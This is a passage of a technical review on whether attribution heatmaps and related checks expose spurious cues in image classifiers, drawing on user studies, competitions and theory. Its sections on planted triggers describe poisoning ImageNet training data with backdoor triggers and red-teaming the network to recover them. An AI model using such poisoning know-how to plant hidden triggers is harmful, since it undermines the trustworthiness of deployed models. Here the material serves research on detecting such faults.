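The paper concludes that no method was effective without a warning, and that even with a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the spurious model. This conclusion is fair if success means rejecting the model, since a rating of 3 is only the midpoint of the scale. But without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model one point lower than the clean one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people a little more wary.

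The ratings don't show how many people found the artefact. Someone could give a lower rating because a heatmap looked messy, without knowing what was wrong with the model.

### When a trained detector succeeds

Either the explanations lacked the necessary information or people couldn't see it. To find out which, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or image-wide noise in two collections of simple computer-generated shapes.

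For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The detector learned from labelled explanations of 70 models from each group. It then used a single explanation of each of the remaining 60 models to predict whether that model relied on the artefact.

In theory, the detector's loss measures how different the two groups' explanations are. An ideal detector would have an average loss of 1 − D bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the explanations of both groups follow the same distribution, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Real detectors were rarely close enough to ideal for this relationship to hold, so the researchers instead used accuracy, which would be 50% for guessing.

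| Explanation | Accuracy on 2D shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D shapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate with heatmaps of images that lacked the artefact and did not belong to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues say that these heatmaps show nothing obvious that a person could use. This is their own judgement, since they did not report a user study, but it is plausible that a detector could do better than a person.

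The detector had 140 labelled models to learn from, while someone auditing a model usually has only that model. It could also combine tiny numerical differences across the whole map, which disappear when software turns the numbers into colours. And it could succeed without finding the artefact, because a model that can rely on an easy stripe may learn the shapes less thoroughly, which could change its heatmaps on every image. The detector would then correctly report a fault without showing what the fault was.

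The artefact was also less "unknown" than the paper suggests. The researchers trained a separate detector for each artefact, so the stripe detector was given no description of the stripe but was trained on many models that relied on it. Training a detector on models that use the square and testing it on models that use the stripe would be closer to discovering an unknown artefact.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with invented heatmaps, noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, compared with 1 for a perfect explanation. The detector's accuracy differed much more, at 82% for the perfect heatmaps and 51% for the noise. It couldn't reach 100% because a perfect heatmap gives no sign of the cue on an image from another class that doesn't contain it. The criticism may apply less to the X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues found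 almost no similarity between two random images of the size they used.

### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted a rarer fault by training an ImageNet classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appeared. An ordinary test set contains few or no triggers, so a user could look through many of its heatmaps without seeing a trigger.

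They used twelve triggers of three types:

- *Patches.* A smiley face anywhere in the image makes the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.
- *Styles.* An image redrawn with the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream" every time.
- *Natural objects.* A photograph that contains a fork becomes "cicada" 31% of the time.

They altered only one in every 3,000 training images to plant each patch or style trigger. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

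They first tested 16 attribution tools without users, measuring how well each heatmap matched the position of a patch in the image. Most tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which masks one region at a time, beat it consistently.

The scoring was a little unfair to the tools, though, because two of the four patches work only on one kind of object. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet an "orangutan", but the researchers trained the network not to react to the star on other objects. The star and the wallet together cause the wrong label, which is an AND interaction, yet a heatmap that highlighted both would get a lower score for including the wallet.

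The user study tested feature synthesis methods instead. These create images that push the network towards a chosen answer, so they don't need a photograph that contains the trigger. If the images for "cicada" keep showing forks, a user might work out that forks trigger that answer. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, creates artificial patches that fool the network, then searches a large collection of photographs for natural patches that affect it in a similar way.

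They showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine methods together. For each trigger, people chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method got people above 50% on average, and none worked for the style triggers. People who saw all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a best result of 49%. If people guessed at random whenever they did not recognise a trigger, they recognised about 42% of the triggers.

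Even this task was easier than real discovery, because the right answer was always on the list and the images were made for a class the researchers knew was affected. Someone checking an unfamiliar ImageNet classifier would have to examine 1,000 classes and think of the possible triggers themselves. However, the participants were members of the public, and experts with more time might have done better.

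### Four secret triggers

The 2024 competition asked researchers to beat the 49%, and one entry did, using an improved version of a generator that makes patches to fool the network. The competition also had a harder challenge. The same network contained four secret triggers, all natural objects, and the entrants had to name them without a list of options. Their guesses were:

| Method | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" |
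|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | **spoon** | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | **spoon** | **carrot** | **chair** | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | **spoon** | basket | **chair** | **potted plant** |
| TextCAVs | **spoon** | **carrot** | **chair** | **potted plant** |
| RFLA-Gen2 | **wooden spoon** | **carrot** | **chair** | **flowerpot** |

This is the best evidence so far that people can discover a planted fault with these tools. However, the entrants were specialists who knew that there were four triggers to find and that all were objects.

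Some of the wrong guesses were associations that any ImageNet classifier might make, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with punching bags. The two methods that found all four triggers could filter out such associations because they compared the network with a clean one. TextCAVs measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of words and ranked the words by the difference. RFLA-Gen2 looked for differences between the two networks' predictions.

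A clean network isn't always available for comparison. Someone who adapts a public classifier to new photographs can compare the adapted network with the original. But if all the available X-rays come from hospitals where the tag is correlated with the disease, there may be no way to train a clean network.

The competition did not solve the problem of style triggers. Casper and colleagues suggest that either the methods can't interpret these triggers or people find them too hard to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues had similar trouble with blur, so cues without a clear outline may be especially hard to find.

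### Newer planted cues

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 also planted a visible cue, but the experimenters knew what it was when they judged the explanations. Birchfield (2026) gives the clearest numbers in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook that he says an AI model largely wrote. One small network learns to distinguish cats from cars using 300 photographs of each. A second network learns from the same photographs, but with a 5 × 5 white marker added to the top-left corner of every car photograph.

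The second network was 98% accurate on the test set with the marker and 63% accurate without it, so it relied on the marker. The experiment then measured how often a heatmap's brightest point fell inside the marker's corner. One type of heatmap was a saliency map, which shows the gradient for each pixel. The other was Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of a late layer into a coarser picture, giving more weight to the maps that matter most for the class.

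| Network and test images | Saliency peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network, marked images | 0% | 0% |
| Marker-trained network, marked images | 96% | 100% |
| Marker-trained network, unmarked images | 56% | 92% |

The corner covers only about 2% of the image, so these hits are not luck. This test and the hospital tag test measure different things, so the absence of false alarms here is not directly comparable with the much worse results for the hospital tag. A clean network's heatmap could show the marker quite brightly and still not count as a false alarm, because its peak is elsewhere.

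Birchfield treats the 92% on unmarked images as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the map reveals the dependence even when the marker is absent. This is plausible, since the network may have learned to check the corner and treat the lack of a marker as evidence for a cat. But a user who didn't know about the marker would see a bright spot over ordinary background and could easily decide that the heatmap was wrong. Birchfield also warns that these tools catch a shortcut only if the user knows to check for it.

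*Learn to Rank* (2026) gives an example where a heatmap at first misses the cue. The experimenters added a small white circle to every ImageNet training image of sunglasses and fine-tuned a classifier on the modified dataset. They then explained this classifier with a separate network trained to produce heatmaps for the original classifier. The first heatmap highlighted ordinary features of the object. The highlight moved to the circle as they adjusted the explainer to the new classifier over up to five rounds. This is an illustration with no success rate, but it suggests that a fast, pre-trained explainer may describe the model it learned from rather than the one the user needs to understand.

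A cue can also cause an error on an image that doesn't contain it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM only highlights regions of the image being classified, so it couldn't reveal the missing patch. The researchers instead found the training image that had most influenced the answer and mapped which of its pixels were responsible. This map highlighted the patch. A user who knew only about the error could have found the cue this way, so the method is promising for discovery, although the paper illustrates it with a single test image.

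### Newer user studies

Many recent user studies don't test whether explanations reveal cues that users don't already suspect. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people had to name an object from a heatmap and a masked image. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people had to say which of two objects in a photograph, if either, a heatmap was highlighting.

These are reasonable tests of whether a heatmap is clear, but they could give low scores to the maps that are most useful for finding a spurious cue. If a classifier recognises dogs by a watermark, a faithful heatmap will highlight the watermark, and people who see only the watermark won't be able to tell that the image shows a dog.

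Trust ratings have a similar problem, because a good explanation should lower trust when a model relies on a spurious cue. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information and made them trust the model's answer.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) did ask people to find spurious concepts. But the study's instructions explained what shortcuts are, gave the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and asked participants to mark anything irrelevant in a list of concepts. For one of the two models, the researchers had also added some possibly spurious concepts to that list. Participants were therefore in a similar position to the people Adebayo and colleagues had warned.

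The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closer to testing whether explanations reveal a cue that users do not already suspect. Participants saw five images with a classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. One of the classifiers was biased, so participants had to work out its rule from the examples and explanations, because they would predict badly if they relied on their own knowledge of the animals.

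The study also included a control that few others have, in which some participants saw heatmaps of whatever naturally stands out to the eye, regardless of the classifier. These participants made worse predictions than those who got no explanation, perhaps because they tried to find meaning in the irrelevant heatmaps.

### Discoveries outside the laboratory

People have also found cues that no experimenter planted. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Heatmaps helped researchers find this fault, so unplanned discovery is possible, at least for a visible mark that appears in many images.

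However, published cases are mostly successes. We don't know how many people looked at heatmaps of a faulty model and noticed nothing, or spent weeks investigating a cue that the model didn't use. Without those numbers, we can't use the horse example to estimate how likely the next user is to find an unsuspected cue.

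## Why do attribution maps miss cues or raise false alarms?

An attribution map can mislead because its scores depend not only on whether the model relies on a cue, but also on how much the cue stands out, whether it occupies one place in the image, and how the model responds to a baseline image that may look nothing like the photograph. Some false alarms occur when the map correctly highlights a feature that the model uses harmlessly.

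### Conspicuous marks get high scores

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps highlight a watermark because the network learned to use it or simply because it stands out. They made three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appears on half of each, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The third has no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version.

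Each score is the chance that a network ranks a random dog image above a random cat image. The first group scored 92.3% on test images with the same 80–20 split but 79.0% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so these networks relied on the watermark. The second group scored about 89% on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then explained the networks' outputs for identical test images with and without the watermark. They used five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. For each map, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. These are the ratios, averaged over cats and dogs:

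| Method | Watermark mostly on dogs in training | Watermark equally common | No watermark in training | Test images without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.0–1.2 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

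The maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to rely on it, and most strongly for networks trained without watermarks. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while the difference between the first two kinds of training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect what stands out in the test image.

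The 2% to 3% figure somewhat understates the effect of training, because half of the images in that comparison had no watermark. For watermarked images alone, the published standard errors imply that training explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. That is still too little for a user to judge a network from one map.

The high scores in the third group aren't necessarily wrong either. These networks scored 89.8% on images without watermarks but 87.1% when half of each class had one, so the watermark did disturb their outputs. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore be faithful, but it doesn't show that the network learned to associate the watermark with dogs. The ratio also ignores signs, so it can't distinguish a watermark that consistently favours "dog" from one that pushes the output in different directions on different images.

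In another test, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 meant the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures looked the same, and newly trained networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the first two groups of networks.

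Reversing the encoding may hide the watermark from Integrated Gradients because the method multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the average slope of the output. With a baseline of 0, a bright pixel of 0.9 and a slope of 2 give a score of 1.8. Reversing the encoding changes the pixel to 0.1 and the slope to −2, so the score becomes −0.2. The baseline of 0 now means white instead of black, and a pale watermark hardly differs from white. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, possibly because they respond more to its edges.

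A second experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles and varied the lightness of the whole image. Some networks had learned to associate dark images with animals and light ones with vehicles, and their accuracy fell from 96.8% to 64.3% when lightness no longer predicted the class. Yet four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images than in darker ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Deconvolution did better, because its scores changed noticeably only for the networks that relied on lightness.

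These results cast doubt on how much the heatmap proved in the case of the horse classifier and the copyright tag. The tag was both informative and conspicuous, so the map might have highlighted it whether or not the classifier relied on it. The same problem could explain why heatmaps of clean models highlighted the hospital tag in the planted-cue tests. However, Clark and colleagues tested only one kind of small network and ran each method on its default settings.

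### Cues that have no location

A heatmap can show where a cue is, but some cues are spread across the whole image. For example, cameras and image-processing software leave faint traces throughout a photograph, and these can correlate with its subject. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) showed in *Invisible Shortcuts* that networks learn to use such traces.

In one experiment, researchers recompressed the ImageNet training photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class. An image received its class's settings with a chosen probability and random settings otherwise. The trained networks learned to recognise objects partly by how the files were compressed. As the probability increased, they did worse on the original test images but better on test images with the same link between settings and class.

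Although the experimenters had changed only the JPEG compression, a simple classifier using the networks' internal features also became better at identifying the camera's make and how much an image had been resized. So someone who correctly suspects a processing trace may still find it difficult to say which one matters.

Similar correlations occur without any manipulation. Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million captioned web images with their camera data intact. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and bird photographs had different exposure times from kitchen photographs. Networks became worse at ignoring camera type when matching two photographs of the same subject if they were trained on a selection of images with stronger links between camera settings and topics.

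These experiments examined the networks' features and predictions, so any conclusion about heatmaps is an inference. Suppose a cue raises the output by 5, and the map's scores must add up to the total change in output. If the cue is a tag of 20 × 20 pixels, each of its pixels gets about 0.0125. If it is a compression trace spread over a 224 × 224 image, each pixel gets about 0.0001, 125 times less. Software usually scales the colours to the highest scores, so the trace could be invisible next to an ordinary object.

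The scores might also concentrate along outlines and textures, where compression changes the pixels most, so the map would look as if the network relied on the object's shape. Even a perfect map would show only which pixels carry traces of compression, not that the network relies on those traces.

Heatmaps missed blurred backgrounds in the planted-cue tests, perhaps because the blur covers a large area and removes the edges that many heatmap methods highlight.

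### Features that only remove noise

A model may use a feature that has no connection with the label because the feature helps it clean up another one. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable. Suppose an X-ray's lung region has a brightness x₁, which is the sum of 3 units from disease, if there is any, and a varying amount from the exposure. An empty part of the background has a brightness x₂, which comes only from the exposure. The model f = x₁ − x₂ then detects the disease perfectly:

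| Scan | Lung x₁ | Background x₂ | Output | Attribution scores with a baseline of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, high exposure | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 | 3 | 7, −4 |
| Ill, low exposure | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 3 | 4, −1 |
| Healthy, high exposure | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4, −4 |
| Healthy, low exposure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −1 |

The background is no brighter for ill patients than for healthy ones, so it doesn't predict disease on its own. But without it, the model couldn't distinguish an ill patient with low exposure from a healthy one with high exposure, because x₁ is 4 for both. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give the scores in the last column. AND interactions assign the same scores to the individual features and zero to the pair, so a list of interactions would make the background look just as suspicious.

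The background's score is faithful, because masking the background in the first scan would raise the output from 3 to 7. It becomes a false alarm if the user concludes from it that the model treats a bright background as evidence about the disease.

Clark and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental papers, several by members of the same team, which found that popular attribution methods systematically give importance to suppressors. The early papers covered linear problems, and later ones extended the results to non-linear problems. One of the papers also found that methods score better on faithfulness tests when they do this, because removing a suppressor makes the model perform worse. Clark and colleagues regard it as a failure, because they think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. That requirement is reasonable for someone looking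 for signs of a disease, but a map that left out suppressors would mislead someone who wants to know what the model computes.

Their watermark experiment gives little support to the idea that suppression is the main cause of the high scores. Networks trained with the watermark equally common on cats and dogs could benefit from learning to subtract it, but their maps gave it less importance than the maps of networks trained without it.

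Testing whether the highlighted feature predicts the label by itself can separate a suppressor from a spurious cue. In the X-ray example, comparing background brightness in ill and healthy patients would show no difference, so rejecting the model because of its heatmap would be a mistake. Suppressors can still cause failures. If a new scanner always records the background as black, x₂ is 0, and a healthy patient with an exposure of 4 gets an output of 4, higher than that of any ill patient in the table.

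### Moving the map onto the object

Some researchers try to train networks to produce better heatmaps. In October 2026, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues examined one such method in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, covering three types of tumour. The method adds a term to the training objective that rewards the network when flipping or cropping a scan changes its Grad-CAM heatmap in the same way. Training does not use the tumours' outlines.

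A ResNet-50 trained this way put its heatmaps on the tumour more often than one with ordinary training, but three tests of faithfulness disagreed about whether the maps had improved:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with the heatmap term |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's peak is inside the tumour | 27.2% | **36.0%** |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | **18.0%** |
| Score when highlighted pixels return first (higher is better) | 0.73 | **0.78** |
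| Score when highlighted pixels disappear first (lower is better) | **0.36** | 0.41 |
| Score for removing highlighted regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The changes of 0.05 are also smaller than the usual variation of about 0.06 to 0.07 between the five patient groups on which the researchers tested the networks. Results for individual tumour types were mixed too. For meningiomas, the score improved from 0.69 to 0.41 when the researchers removed the highlighted pixels first, but worsened from 0.96 to 0.90 when they restored those pixels first.

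The architecture may explain why maps move without becoming more faithful. Grad-CAM used the network's last convolutional stage, where a position near the centre can depend on the entire 384 × 384 scan. The network could therefore store information from elsewhere in the scan at the position corresponding to the tumour. The heatmap would then highlight the tumour even if the pixels that decided the answer were somewhere else. Akter and colleagues did not test this explanation.

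The network could plausibly rely on information outside the tumour in these scans. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from such information, including cues from how people selected the slices. The consistency term wouldn't discourage this, since a map that always highlights the same artefact is also consistent.

The study shows that a heatmap's overlap with a tumour is poor evidence of faithfulness. It doesn't rule out that such training can improve faithfulness, because it covers only one dataset, one type of network, one explanation method and one random seed.

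### What a set of scores leaves open

Better training or a better baseline can't solve every problem with attribution scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can't guarantee better than random guessing at some basic questions about a model. The family includes SHAP, the common software version of Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients. Its members have two properties:

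- *Completeness.* The scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output for the input x minus its average output over the baseline inputs X.
- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model.

Together, these properties determine the scores for any such sum. Feature j gets fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)], which depends only on the model's behaviour at the input and at the baseline.

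The theorem concerns changes to a feature within some distance δ of its present value. It requires at least some of the baseline values to lie outside that range. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in any chosen way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks can represent such functions.

The proof builds models that differ near the input but receive the same score. Suppose a photograph has a watermark of brightness 0.8, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether changing the brightness by up to 0.1 affects the output. Here are three possible models:

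| Model | Output for brightness w from 0.7 to 0.9 | Output at the baseline | Attribution score | Change when w falls from 0.8 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10(w − 0.8) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

Straight lines connect each model's behaviour near 0.8 to its output at the baseline. Models A and B have the same score, although only B responds to a slightly fainter watermark. Models A and C behave identically near the photograph, but their scores are 0 and 5. Bilodeau and colleagues show that we can always produce any score by changing a function outside this range.

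Now suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores whether a model is sensitive to the watermark. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of flagging any model that responds, and its specificity is its lowest chance of clearing any model that doesn't. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to flag sensitive models at least 80% of the time, it therefore cannot be guaranteed to clear insensitive models more than 20% of the time. Flagging 80% of models at random, without using the scores, would do equally well.

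This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for every model in the class, but the networks that training normally produces might be easier to judge. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in nearly all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. But the image tests changed only one pixel at a time, which could easily leave a network's output unchanged even if the network relies on a 2,000-pixel watermark.

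The theorem's definition of a spurious feature is also narrower than the usual one. It depends only on whether the output responds to changes near the feature's present value, not on whether the feature should matter. For a sum of separate functions, the score does show how the output changes when the watermark is set to its baseline value. In model C, replacing the watermark with black lowers the output by 5. This guarantee disappears when features interact, as when the dog's watermark had a Shapley value of 4/3 although masking it alone changed nothing.

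Networks that make similar predictions can have different maps in practice too. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several architectures to predict how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated images. Some predicted the ratings about equally well, but their heatmaps generally agreed only weakly. The networks may have used different cues (the VGG networks mainly tracked image quality), so this is not a direct example of the theorem.

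### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a watermark's brightness matters, the user can try many brightness values and look at the outputs. For one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that never flags an insensitive model and catches a sensitive one with probability

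1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where n is the number of runs, δ is the range of values to try, ε is the smallest change in output that counts, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance of detection.

The number of runs the test needs rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. In one example with ten watermark pixels, it needs about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. The only thing assumed about the model is its steepest slope. Checking only whether removing the entire watermark changes the model's answer takes two images, one with the watermark and one without.

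Direct testing also requires the user to choose the feature, so it can only confirm a cue that someone already suspects. The user can still use a heatmap to decide what to test, as long as they don't treat it as the result.

### Do interactions escape the theorem?

A full list of interactions avoids part of the problem because it contains more information than one score per feature. For example, it can show effects that cancel out in a single feature's score.

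The theorem's construction still applies to changes that masking doesn't make. The following example extends its argument to interactions, which is not a result that Bilodeau and colleagues state. Models A and B both return 0 for the original photograph and when its watermark is masked. If the other features contribute separately and equally in both models, the two models give the same output under every mask. All the AND and OR effects are calculated from those outputs, so the same fitting procedure gives the same list of effects for both models. No rule based on that list could be used to detect that only B responds to a slightly fainter watermark.

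More masked versions of the same photograph wouldn't reveal the difference between models A and B unless some included intermediate brightness values. Using several baselines could reveal it, but another pair of models could agree at all of those baselines and still differ at brightness values between them.

The list alone also can't show how the network treats other photographs. Suppose a network outputs "dog" whenever a photograph contains both a watermark and a cat's ears. In a watermarked photograph of a dog, no masked version contains a cat's ears, so the watermark appears in no interaction. The list would be complete and exact for that photograph, but the network would still misclassify a watermarked photograph of a cat.

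Calculating lists for many photographs would make such a miss less likely, as long as some of them showed watermarked cats. But a user who already suspects the watermark can test it with fewer runs by comparing photographs with and without it. The 1,024 runs needed for one ten-block list would be enough to compare 512 photographs this way.

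## Which other checks find spurious patterns in vision models?

The most direct check is to edit a suspected cue in an image and see whether the model's answer changes, but someone has to suspect the cue first. Other methods can suggest what to test. They compare heatmaps across many images, remove pieces of one image, trace an answer back to the training data or generate altered images. They differ in what the user must already have and in how researchers have tested them:

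| Check | What the user needs | How researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Editing images | A suspected cue, and a way to add or remove it | Changes in outputs and in accuracy on different groups of images |
| Grouping heatmaps | Many images, and a person to interpret the groups | Agreement with known labels for the cue |
| Shortcut groups | Labels for a suspected attribute, and balanced data | Share of errors found, and group accuracy after an intervention |
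| Token discarding | A vision transformer, and boxes around the objects | Mostly inspection of the flagged images |
| Training feature attribution | The training images and the model's parameters | Example cases, and retraining on masked images |
| Generated counterexamples | An image generator, and someone who can recognise the classes | Group accuracy after retraining |

### Editing the suspected cue

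A user who suspects that a classifier recognises dogs by a watermark can test this by editing images. Adding the watermark to photographs of cats shows whether it can change the answer, removing it from photographs of dogs shows whether the classifier depends on it, and moving it to another corner shows whether its position matters. A single edit can mislead, as in the earlier example, where removing the watermark from a complete dog changed nothing but adding it to a masked dog raised the output. The user should also paste in an unrelated mark of the same size, because any edit can change the output by covering something up or leaving an unnatural edge.

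To measure how often the cue causes errors, the user can sort test images by class and by whether they contain the cue, then calculate the accuracy in each group. A few edited images don't show this. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender calculated these accuracies for classifiers trained on small, heavily biased datasets. In the datasets below, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images. A network that used only the cue would therefore be 98% accurate on similar data, but its average accuracy over the four groups would be 50%.

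| Task | Cue | Accuracy on images with the same bias | Average of the four groups, new images | Worst group, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the square bright or dark? | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Is the person smiling? | How opaque a watermark is | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

Both tests query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and both need a hypothesis, which can come from a heatmap.

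Errors can supply hypotheses too. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from the mistakes of GPT-4o, a model that answers questions about images:

1. They collected the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong, out of 55,911 from public benchmarks.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading feature might explain, and named the feature. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
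3. For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. The researchers kept a pattern if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate when the feature was present.

This left 124 patterns. In a typical case, somebody holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

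The last step is fairly lenient. If a model were right half the time on both sets of pictures, chance would produce a gap of 30 points about 13% of the time, and a pattern passed if any one of three models showed such a gap. Some of the 124 patterns may therefore be flukes. Others, such as taking a mannequin for a real person, look more like ordinary mistakes than spurious correlations.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 23% to 51% on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, compared with 41% for guessing, and from 64% to 85% on randomly chosen questions from the same benchmarks. No model did better than guessing on the original photographs, which is less surprising because GPT-4o had already failed on all of them. The random questions are also an easy comparison. The matched pictures without the feature would be fairer,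 but the main comparison of the 15 models leaves them out.

Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the generated pictures from 43% to 58%. Training helped more. After training on generated pictures of some patterns, a small Qwen model improved from 35% to 78% on photographs of other patterns, although its overall performance fell by about 14%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't describe current systems.

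### Grouping heatmaps

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one at a time. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed a way to sort them, in the work that described the horse classifier and its copyright tag. Researchers often call such a fault a "Clever Hans" effect, after a real horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The method is Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy:

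1. Make a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, with stronger links for closer matches.
3. Use these links to give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, so that similar heatmaps end up close together.
4. Plot the coordinates, look for groups, and have a person decide what strategy each group represents.

In one simple demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros were red. The heatmaps formed two clear groups, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

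Delzer and Bender found SpRAy much less reliable on harder images. It sorted the squares by background brightness almost perfectly. On the faces, it identified 30 images of unsmiling people as having a bold watermark, but only six had one. For a classifier that recognised blond hair partly by the person's gender, it produced no usable groups.

Some of the groups reflected other features. The tissue images were grouped by whether a black bar covered part of the picture, and the hair images by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for the hospital's colour cast and for gender. But the black bar appeared in only one class, so the network may have used it. They didn't test this, although covering or adding the bar would have been a simple test.

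Standard clustering software almost never found useful groups, so the researchers outlined the groups by hand. They already knew what the cue was, and they doubt that someone who didn't know could get the same results.

### Finding several shortcuts for one attribute

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start from an attribute that the user already suspects. The aim is to find out where in the image the network picks it up, which may differ from one set of images to another. In one of their examples, a network looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the suspected attribute is the patient's sex. The method has five steps:

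1. Train a reference network for the same task on data in which the attribute doesn't predict the label. Train another network on these data to recognise the attribute.
2. Make a heatmap of each test image from all three networks, divide it into a grid and rank the cells.
3. Find the cells where the suspect network agrees with the attribute network more than the reference network would explain. These are the shortcut cells. A similar calculation gives the task cells.
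4. Sort the resulting maps into eight recurring patterns, or shortcut groups. An image can belong to several.
5. Mask or weaken the shortcut cells and see whether the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of images narrows.

Agreement in the third step can also mean that both networks rank a cell *lower* than expected, so a shortcut cell isn't always one that the network relies on.

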